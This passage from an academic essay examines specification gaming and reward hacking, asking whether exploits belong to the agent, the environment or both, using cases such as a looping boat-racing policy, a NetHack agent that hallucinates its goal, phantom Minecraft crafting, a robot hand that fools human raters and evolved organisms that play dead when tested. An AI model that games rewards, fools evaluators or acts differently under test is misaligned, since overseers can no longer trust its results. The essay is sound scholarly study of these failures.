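Their practical worry is that if the public thinks of an AI model as an agent, the company that developed it can avoid responsibility by blaming the model when something goes wrong. Timaite and Castelle raise a similar objection to actor-network theory, following the sociologist Monica Casper, who asked in 1994 what makes a fetus an agent. Casper argued that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from human power and accountability. She also objected that actor-network theorists take the categories of human and non-human as given, when they should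 ask how people come to sort things into them.

It isn't clear that the deflection works. Timaite and Castelle mention experiments by Stuart and Kneer (2021) suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable. A company might still try to shift the blame, and a court might respond differently from the people in an experiment.

Relational descriptions can also obscure human responsibility. "The boat cheated" leaves out whoever chose the score, but saying that the score, the lagoon, the learner and the audience produced the circling together can make it seem that nobody in particular was responsible. Suchman is aware of this danger and insists that distributing agency doesn't remove responsibility. For her, responsibility means understanding what an arrangement does and taking part in changing it, not identifying an author in any simple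 sense. This is hard to apply when someone has to decide who should have checked the reward.

Francis Lee, in *Reassembling Agency* (2025), keeps more of actor-network theory. He has studied bioscience laboratories on and off since 2011 through interviews, observation and documents. He found that scientists themselves argue about how much to leave to human judgement and how much to machines, and he calls this work "agencing". Biologists who study limb regeneration in a handful of animals want to know each specimen well, and people who work this way worry that algorithms will spoil the data. A laboratory that processes huge numbers of samples can't look closely at each one, so its staff rely on algorithms to remove noise. In machine learning, people focus on preparing data and checking a model's predictions against a reference set.

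One computer scientist told Lee about a model that was supposed to detect depression in mothers' faces. It picked up differences in expression, but it also grouped the data by person, which he hadn't asked for. He was fascinated by its ability to find such patterns. If the model had instead scored well by identifying each mother from earlier pictures and using her identity to predict whether she was depressed, the same ability would have been an exploit.

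Lee revises actor-network theory in two ways. Early studies concentrated on powerful actors, and he joins later scholars in asking who has room to choose, and where in the network. He also wants researchers to study how scientists debate these arrangements, since scientists understand that their tools affect what they can do. His three styles of work are simplified types, and he built one of his scenes from several conversations. His account is good evidence that scientists have these debates, but it doesn't show how common each style is or what, if anything, a machine contributes beyond what scientists say it does.

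### The boat in each vocabulary

Latour would count the lagoon, the reappearing targets, the score and the learning algorithm as actors, because the boat would have behaved differently without any one of them. He would treat the circling as an effect of their association. This is accurate, but it mostly restates what we already knew from OpenAI's account and simple arithmetic.

The makers of CoastRunners could award points for hitting targets because they expected players to already want to win the race. In Akrich's terms, that wish was part of the game's script, and players were supposed to supply it. OpenAI kept the scoring system but replaced the human player with a learner that didn't come with that wish. This also fits Lee's point that laboratories import choices along with their tools. OpenAI took over a scoring choice that game designers had made for human players, much as the developers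 of NERO took over a bug along with their game engine.

Suchman's theory describes people, so it's a stretch to call the boat's steering situated action. The policy may well have responded to each screen without a plan, but a thermostat also responds to each temperature without one. Her account fits OpenAI's researchers better. They had described in advance what success would look like, and their description, like any plan, left things out. They could see what was missing once the boat was in the lagoon.

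Only the researchers, not the boat, had an intention. In Pickering's terms, the boat's circling was resistance to their goal, and the remedies they proposed, such as learning from human players, were attempts at accommodation.

Simon would attribute the shape of the boat's path to the lagoon, as he attributed the shape of the ant's path to the beach. Beer would write one equation for the policy and another for the game, and treat the circling as a product of both. Timaite and Castelle would say that the boat becomes an agent only when someone treats it as one, and would ask who does so and what that person or group gains.

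### Three claims that are easy to confuse

These descriptions support different conclusions, and a relational reading of specification gaming can mean at least three things.

The causal claim is that an exploit depends on every part of the configuration: the agent, the search process, the objective, the environment and the designers' expectations. Latour's test and Beer's equations both make this claim precise. Suchman defends a version of it in *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (Suchman and Thimm, 2024). Expectations fit the claim less well than the other parts do. OpenAI's belief that a high score meant good racing influenced which reward it chose, but once training had begun, the boat would have circled regardless of what anyone expected.

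The claim about classification is that behaviour counts as gaming only relative to what someone expected. If the makers of a different game had asked for a boat that circles a lagoon, the same policy would have been a success. The standard definition by Krakovna and colleagues already implies this, since it refers to an intended outcome. Timaite and Castelle make the same kind of argument about agency rather than gaming.

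The exclusionary claim, the strongest of the three, is that no property of the agent explains the exploit. Only this claim would justify attributing all specification gaming entirely to the arrangement. Latour comes close to it when he denies that purposes belong to humans or objects, as do Suchman and Weber when they deny that autonomy is intrinsic. But none of them was writing about exploits, and neither denial amounts to saying that an agent's internal properties explain nothing.

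The exclusionary claim doesn't follow from the other two. Salt needs water to dissolve, and a cook may call the result brine or ruined soup, but the structure of salt still helps explain why it dissolves and sand doesn't. The causal claim even counts against the exclusionary one, because it includes the agent among the parts that produce the behavior. If the circling depends on the policy, some property of the policy helps explain it, even if that property is only a set of weights that turns the boat left at the right moment.

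A defender could weaken the claim to say that no property of the agent explains the exploit by itself, but this repeats the causal claim. Or the defender could say that the explanation never needs a goal or intention inside the agent. That version is worth debating, and whether it is true depends on what is inside the creatures and policies.

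## Does anything in an evolved creature or a simple policy count as a goal?

Researchers regularly ascribe goals, and sometimes much more, to evolved creatures and simple policies. Lehman and colleagues write that the Q*bert player "learns to commit suicide to kill its enemy", and that evolution "figured out" how to get NERO's robots up a wall. OpenAI warned that a badly chosen reward can lead an agent to "subvert its environment". Dharna and colleagues say the NetHack agents did not know that their behaviour was undesirable, yet they credit Ofria's digital organisms with an "understanding of the test". The claim that these systems have no goals therefore needs an argument.

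### Which words explain anything

One way to check whether such a word adds anything is to replace it with a plain description of the mechanism and see whether any predictions are lost. For example, the Q*bert player jumps off the edge when an enemy is next to it, the enemy follows, and the score goes up. Calling the jump "suicide" adds no testable prediction to this description.

"Recognise" is a better word. If we say that Ofria's organisms recognised the test inputs, we predict that they would stop playing dead if he changed those inputs. Saying that they understood the test would commit us to further predictions, for instance that they could identify a test by some other sign, and Ofria did not report that they could.

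Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips of a robot hand trying to grasp an object, and the learning algorithm worked out a reward from their choices. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. The researchers wrote that policies like this "trick the evaluators". The word fits the effect, since people were fooled, but it isn't needed to explain the behavior, because the policy only had to be rewarded for positions that looked right from one camera. The researchers fixed the problem without a theory of what the hand believed, by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

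"Did not know" is ambiguous. It can describe something that has beliefs but lacks a particular one, like a person who doesn't know the time, or something that has no beliefs at all, like a stone. Dharna and colleagues go on to say that the NetHack agents were "simply maximizing the feedback provided to them". If this means that the agents were trying to get feedback, it ascribes a goal to them and could be false, even though it sounds like a modest technical description.

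### Three philosophical accounts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He calls this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches on the heat below a set temperature" and "it tries to keep the room at that temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo is a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win" is by far the simpler description.

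Sims's falling creature is like the stone. Its fall can be predicted from its height and gravity, and assuming that it wants speed adds the wrong prediction that it would try something else to cover ground once it was lying flat. The boat is more like AlphaGo. "It heads for the next target" is much shorter than a list of weights, and it predicts the circling. "It wants to win the race", roughly what OpenAI had hoped for, predicts badly. But "it wants points" and "it wants to hit targets" make the same predictions in the lagoon, so the boat's behaviour there doesn't favour either.

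Dennett doesn't require a system to have a separate internal state that stands for its goal, so a boat could have a goal in his sense without having an intention.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why earlier versions of it were copied. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. By the same reasoning, the tall creature's height had the function of producing speed through falling, so the fall was not a malfunction, even though Sims wanted the creature to walk. The program that deleted the files of correct answers had no ancestors that left more copies because they deleted files, so on this account the deletion had no function, even though it raised the score.

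A function is still not a goal, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't represent the circulation. For Millikan, a representation is roughly a sign that one part of a system produces and another part uses, and that does its job by corresponding to something in the world. The rigid tower has nothing like that, but a digital organism that Lehman and colleagues describe may. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Its count tracked how far it had gone and controlled when it stopped, so the count plausibly represented distance, though the organism encoded the end of the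 trail only as the number at which it stopped.

Philosophers in Millikan's tradition usually accept that trial-and-error learning can create functions too. If so, the boat's habit of turning towards a target had a function, but it's hard to say which. Turning led to hits, which led to points, and both facts help explain why training strengthened the habit. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem in frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. The frog's eye may represent flies, food or just dark specks.

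The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways in which biologists attribute agency. Sometimes they treat an organism as an agent with a goal, such as surviving or reproducing. At other times they treat natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants. Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents can be legitimate if their traits work together towards a single end, but he is more sceptical about treating selection as one.

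His distinction separates "the creature cheated" from "evolution cheated". The tower's height and stiffness work together, though with so few traits this is easy to achieve. Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder's choices, which reflect the breeder's goals. By that comparison, the goals in Sims's program belong to Sims, who didn't want creatures that fell over, even if the explicit standard in a fitness function makes selection seem more like an agent there than in nature. For the boat, the same distinction separates the policy from the learning algorithm.

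All these applications to the creature and the boat are reconstructions. The three philosophers developed their accounts mainly for people, animals and natural selection.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches something move around a grid and compares two explanations. If it is a device, it follows a table of reactions, so that its next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it chooses the best moves for reaching some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each explanation gives the observed moves a probability, and if the observer starts out neutral, Bayes' rule gives

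P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the possible goals were four coloured balloons. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 250 million times as probable as the agent explanation. They call running in circles a prototypical case of behaving like a device.

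It would be a mistake to apply that result directly to the boat. Running in circles didn't bring the thing closer to any of the four balloons, but circling did earn the boat points. Suppose we add a fifth goal that makes each of the 25 moves the single best one, as reappearing targets might. The formula averages over every possible error rate ε, so an agent that makes no mistakes gets

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)²⁵ dε = 1/26

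Each of the five goals starts with a fifth of the weight, which lowers the probability of the moves under the agent explanation to 1/130. Under the device explanation, the same moves have a probability of about 1 in 66 million. The agent explanation is therefore favored by about 500,000 to one, although the system has done nothing differently.

Anyone can invent a goal to fit a path after seeing it. To counter this, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less initial weight to goals with long descriptions. "Hit the targets" is a short description in a game full of targets, so it would probably still count as a goal. The falling creature would still be classed as a device, because "keep the joints stiff" is about as short as a description can be.

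### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction we can get from "the mouse wants cheese" is that it will go to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice is

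0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50

A fifty-fifty guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

The measure can give simple systems too high a score. Suppose a tower could either lock its joints or bend them, and falls faster with them locked. If it always locks them, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of speed, even if it has no sensors and its joints are merely stuck.

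This measure can also give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one in the reward function. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal. The best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies could now do well by luck. But it still scored high for some goal, because it always headed for the nearest squares in the area. The boat might likewise score high for hitting three particular targets and lower for earning points in general.

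MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is allowed to be its own actions, so the result depends heavily on what the experimenter chooses to measure. The result also covers only the situations in the test. They thought examining the inside of a network might eventually work better, but considered the methods for doing so immature.

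### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't qualify. The paper uses this example to criticize a test by Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent.

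They illustrate this with a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It gets to the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If an experimenter changes the 90% to 10%, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to the left had been going right because of where the cheese was. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this idea. The agency is called "functional" because the definition doesn't require conscious experience.

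Kenton and colleagues then consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat would keep working as before, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, in most reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change.

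They don't discuss the boat, but it's easy to see how the test would apply to it. In the invented example, looping beat racing only because the targets reappeared. An experimenter could make the targets stay down once hit, or swap the left and right keys, and then compare the frozen policy with one that keeps training.

| | Targets stay down once hit | Left and right keys swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | May keep circling the empty lagoon | Probably steers away from the targets |
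| Policy plus further training | Learns to race, if the algorithm finds the better policy | Learns the new keys |

A frozen policy can still react to what is on the screen. If the lagoon were empty, it might head for targets elsewhere, but it would be applying its old rule to new input. A network with memory is a harder case, because it might detect during a game that the keys were swapped and start to compensate. It would then arguably pass the test without further training.

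Researchers in digital evolution have run something close to this experiment by accident. Lehman and colleagues describe how David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The arm's main motor turned out to be completely disabled. The evolved networks still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. A network evolved with a working motor would probably have failed with the motor disabled, but the evolutionary algorithm produced one that could do without it.

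Sims did much the same on purpose when he let the creatures settle before scoring began. An existing tower could not have adapted to the change, but new runs of the program produced creatures that walked.

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need an intention to pass Kenton and colleagues' test. It passes because it tries out each candidate in the current environment, so a change in the environment changes which candidates reproduce. The algorithm didn't have to represent swinging the arm before a network first did it.

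The test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the boat race includes hits on targets but leaves out the score, Kenton and colleagues' method will label the hits as the system's goal. To find out whether the points or the targets drive its behavior, the experimenter has to break the connection between them.

### What training rewards and what a policy pursues

The post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent's learning from the target states the agent tries to bring about. The two are hard to distinguish in people, who keep learning while they act. Once a system has stopped training, the success metric no longer changes its behavior. Points were the boat's success metric but may not have been what it was trying to get.

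Turner's argument about reward explains how this can happen. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. Suppose the boat hits a target because one part of the network responds to targets and another part turns the boat towards them. The reward then tends to strengthen those parts. If nothing in the network was predicting points at the time, the reward had no existing desire for points to strengthen, though training could still create one later.

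Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. To test the boat, an experimenter could build one lagoon where hitting targets earns nothing and another where the score rises while the boat sits still, with the score visible on the screen. A boat that kept knocking over worthless targets would be following the targets rather than the score. OpenAI didn't report a test like this. A policy might learn to follow the score if the value of a target changed from game to game, because it would then do better by reading the score on the screen.

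In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already separated a reward from something that usually went with it. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Unlike the boat's reward, this one was correct, because the agent earned it only for getting the coin, but training still produced a policy that mostly moved to the right.

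The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often, though the difference may not mean much. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

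Researchers later found ways to prevent the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and then placed the training coins at random within the rightmost 20% of the level. This change was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere. *CoinRun* presents a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information. It turned back for coins in places where the standard agent got stuck.

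The term "goal misgeneralisation" implies that the policy has a goal, and these results don't show that it does. Going right and jumping over things could be a reflex. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, something moved along the walls of its grid, and a rule for turning whenever there was a wall in front explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding walls.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Langosco and colleagues had trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, and in 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and others examined one of the trained networks. They found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and by changing the activity in those channels they could partly control where the mouse went. An internal state represented a place and guided movement towards it, which comes close to an intention. The finding also fits Turner's argument, because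 the channels tracked the cheese rather than the reward.

### Where an intention is missing

The case against intention is strongest for the simplest bodies, such as Krčah's static towers and Sims's rigid creatures. Nothing had to happen inside either of them for the exploit to work, so we don't need an intention to explain it. Sims's twitching swimmers are a less clear case, because their sensors and circuits could have represented the position of a joint, though not the simulator error that made twitching effective.

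Evolutionary algorithms and simple methods like REINFORCE adapt when the world changes, but they don't represent an exploit before they find it. Some other learning algorithms predict the results of actions before taking them, so this isn't true of every search process.

The boat's policy is the hardest to judge. It probably didn't cheat on purpose, since pixels and a score could hardly have taught it that circling wasn't how a race is meant to be run. But it may well have represented the next target and steered towards it, as the mouse's network did with cheese. If so, it intended to hit the target, and the exploit arose because OpenAI wanted something else. This is a guess, because OpenAI described what the boat did but not what was inside its network.

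## Is specification gaming a property of the agent and environment together?

Specification gaming is largely a property of the agent and environment together. Whether a system ends up with an exploit depends on both the learner and the environment, and whether the behaviour counts as an exploit depends on what people wanted. But properties of the learner still help explain exploits, so the exclusionary claim that no property of the agent explains them is false. Nobody designed the experiments discussed here to test relational theories, so treating them as tests is an after-the-fact interpretation.

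### Changing the environment

If the causal claim is right, changing the environment should sometimes remove or create an exploit even when the learner stays the same. Dharna and colleagues guessed, for example, that the boat would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon. They also describe a case in which researchers actually changed a rule.

Researchers who train simulated humanoid robots to walk usually end the trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the cutoff, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground would collect penalties for wasted energy, and the learning algorithm would count these against the earlier good steps.

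In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sumeet Batra and his colleagues present an algorithm that collects many different gaits, and they use it to train a humanoid. The algorithm sorts gaits by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, keeps the best of each kind, and steers training towards kinds that are missing or could be better. The team assumed that a robot could never move with both feet off the ground the whole time. They told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the height limit, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

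Removing the limit let a fallen robot keep earning reward. Suppose a trial can last 1,000 steps and the robot falls by step 30. The limit would end the trial there, so gliding would earn almost nothing. If the limit were removed, the robot could glide for another 970 steps.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

A NetHack experiment provides better evidence because the researchers changed both the environment and the training. In one task, the agent earns a reward for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. An untrained agent almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from.

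In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues added another reward. They showed a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which message in each pair was more promising. They then trained a small network to turn these preferences into a number, and trained the agent on both this number and the task's own reward.

The resulting agent completed the task in about 30% of games, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Earlier methods that didn't learn from human players had made no real progress. But the agent almost never went past the first level. It survived there, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating it made the agent's character hallucinate, so other monsters' appearances changed. The agent then stopped attacking and stayed close to a monster until the monster happened to look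 like the Oracle. The program that checked for success identified the Oracle by its appearance, so it marked the task as complete.

The exploit depended on several parts of the setup. An agent trained on the task's reward alone didn't find it. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that a hallucinating player couldn't succeed, the same method produced agents that found the real Oracle, though less often. Even with the original check, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle after they reworded their instructions to the language model with almost no change in meaning.

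It's debatable whether the added reward belongs to the learner or the specification. Dharna and colleagues treat it as part of a more powerful search method, which makes sense because the game and its test for success stayed the same. But the agent was also trained to accumulate it. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but bad behaviour when combined.

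### Same environment, different learners

The reward stayed the same in an experiment with the building game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, rewarding it for each item it obtained along the way, such as planks, a crafting table and simpler pickaxes.

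Dharna and colleagues report a flaw in how the reward program detected these items. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared there without the player having made it. The player couldn't use the item, but the program rewarded it anyway. An agent that started from the general network learned to exploit this flaw, but one that started from a version given extra training in imitating the first few minutes of play did not.

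The researchers suspect that the extra practice gave the second agent a stronger habit of making real tools. A phantom crafting table earns one point but brings the agent no closer to a diamond pickaxe, which earns eight and requires a real table. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised each agent for straying from its starting behaviour, which would have helped preserve good habits.

This evidence is weaker than the NetHack results. Dharna and colleagues say phantom crafting probably explains why the first agent couldn't even learn what it needed to make a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that an agent trained from the general network learned to mine iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe, and got stuck only when it had to smelt the ore. The two accounts may describe different experiments. The published results also come from single training runs, so chance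 could explain some of the difference.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the learner more systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of COVID policy, a simulated patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly at a certain level.

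In one traffic task, the learner controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows why this worked. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres a second and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it waits so long that its whole journey takes ten minutes, the other ten travel at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds.

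| | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20 m/s | 50 seconds |
| The car stops | 22.7 m/s | 91 seconds |

Greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks controlled the plane better, so it survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

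Later results are also mixed. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently when the preferences came from a language model with 70 billion parameters than from versions with 7 or 13 billion. Since success on that task mostly meant hallucinating, the larger model probably led to more exploitation. In Minecraft, the more practised agent seems to have exploited less. Greater capability can make both exploits and better alternatives achievable.

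### Why the blame doesn't divide into shares

If an exploit needs both a certain learner and a certain environment, there may be no answer to how much each contributed. An invented version of the boat race shows why. Suppose boats either learn from scratch or begin by imitating human racers, and they train on tracks with or without a lagoon. The table gives the percentage of training runs that end with a boat going in circles.

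| | Lagoon | No lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from scratch | 80% | 0% |
| Imitates racers first | 0% | 0% |

Removing the lagoon prevents all of the circling, and so does starting with imitation instead of learning from scratch. If we credit each factor with the circling that its removal would prevent, the lagoon and learning from scratch each account for 80 percentage points, although there are only 80 to explain. We could assign 40 to each, but no cell in the table shows the lagoon alone causing 40% circling.

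The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in 1974. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each.

Shares would make sense if the effects simply added together. If the top row of the table were 80% and 50%, and the bottom row 30% and 0%, the lagoon would add 30 points for either kind of learner, and learning from scratch would add 50 points on either track.

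Lewontin also warned that statistics can appear to measure each cause's share of an effect when they don't. With the original table, if nine tracks in ten have a lagoon and half the boats learn from scratch, a standard analysis of variance would attribute nine times as much of the variation to the learner as to the track. If half the tracks have a lagoon and nine boats in ten learn from scratch, it would attribute nine times as much to the track as to the learner. The attribution changes because the mix of boats and tracks has changed, even though the causes of circling are the same.

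The agent or the environment can still explain why two runs differ. If two boats train on the same track with a lagoon and only one of them circles, the difference comes from how they learned. If two boats learn from scratch in the same way on different tracks and behave differently, the difference comes from the track. Asking whether the boat or the lagoon was responsible therefore makes sense when comparing two runs, but not when explaining a single run.

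The causal claim goes too far when it includes every part of the configuration. Krčah's static towers would have scored just as well without their controllers, and OpenAI's expectations no longer affected the result once training had begun. Researchers have to work out case by case which parts an exploit depends on.

### Success depends on the environment too

One objection to the causal claim is that it applies to everything a learner does. Whether a boat finishes the race also depends on the track, the scoring and its training, and Sims's creatures that swam as intended needed simulated water as much as the twitching ones did. If so, the claim doesn't distinguish gaming from other learned behavior.

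The objection is right, but we can still distinguish factors that favour the exploit from those that also help the intended behaviour. In NetHack, the exploit required fighting skill to kill the yellow mold, but the same skill helped an agent survive the journey to the real Oracle. The check's failure to account for hallucination helped only an agent that hallucinated, so the check was the obvious thing to repair.

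This comparison assumes that we know which behaviour the designers intended. Gaming differs from success in how it relates to that intention, which the causes of the behaviour don't establish on their own.

### A definition without a mind

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) represent the purpose as a "true" reward. They define a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. This definition requires a true reward, an environment, and a set of policies to choose from, but it doesn't refer to a mind.

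They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. This makes the reward a hackable proxy for what the owner values. If the robot instead earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise its reward while lowering the value to the owner. A higher reward requires a net gain of at least one of those two rooms, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen in exchange.

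Whether the reward is hackable depends on what the robot can do, even when the reward and the owner's wishes stay the same. Suppose the robot has to go through the attic to reach the other rooms, and always cleans the attic on the way. The attic-only reward then becomes unhackable, because the robot can increase its reward only by going from cleaning nothing to cleaning the attic, perhaps along with other rooms.

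If the robot can reach every room directly and also choose at random, the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which was safe before, becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that cleans the attic one time in ten, and otherwise does nothing, earns more reward, 0.1 on average, but is worth only 0.1 to its owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Limiting the set to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. If the set is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that avoids both cases. The reward for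 the attic and bedroom is one example.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the result for finite sets. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the result fails if these descriptions all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the definition from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real world. Cheney's vibrating robots seem to fit this definition, since they moved fast only where the physics was wrong.

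The paper then proves that every exploitable simulator has a corresponding case of reward hacking, in which the physics is fixed and two rewards rank the same two policies differently. This supports Krakovna and colleagues' decision to count the environment as part of the specification. The reverse isn't always true. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and every policy in the set chooses buttons without regard to the situation, no error in the physics can change which policy does better.

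The definition can be very hard or very easy to satisfy, depending on which policies it is applied to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict", and in one proof applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. The resulting guarantee is much weaker than one that covers all policies.

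Skalse and colleagues also note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair of policies even if no learning algorithm would ever find one of them, so it covers exploits that are possible, and the learner helps determine whether they happen. NetHack's success check was hackable before anyone trained an agent on it, but it took a particular kind of training to produce an agent that hallucinated the Oracle.

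### Who decides what counts as gaming?

The claim about classification is that behaviour is gaming only relative to what someone wanted or expected. A robot that walked on its elbows is a good test of it, because the robot behaved very similarly to Krčah's upside-down jumpers, but Lehman and colleagues put the two in different categories.

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, such as a broken leg. They used an evolutionary algorithm to prepare a large collection of gaits in simulation, looking for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground. The algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The test ignored the first few tenths of a second, so steps the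 robot took before turning over didn't count.

Krčah's jumpers also turned upside down and did well on a measurement of the part that had started at the bottom. Lehman and colleagues list the jumpers under misspecified fitness functions because Krčah wanted creatures that jumped, and his weren't jumping. They list the elbow-walker under unexpected but valid solutions because Cully's team wanted as many ways of walking as possible, and a robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows.

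A robot arm in the same collection shows that the experimenters' purpose affects whether a behaviour counts as an exploit or a success. Researchers used the same kind of algorithm to find many ways of moving a small box around a table. In one experiment they disabled the gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push the box. Instead, the algorithm found ways of hitting the box that forced the gripper open, so that the arm could pick it up. Lehman and colleagues say this undermined the experimenters' intent, and they class it as an exploit of faulty software or hardware. It would have been a success if Cully's team had found it while looking for ways to cope with damage.

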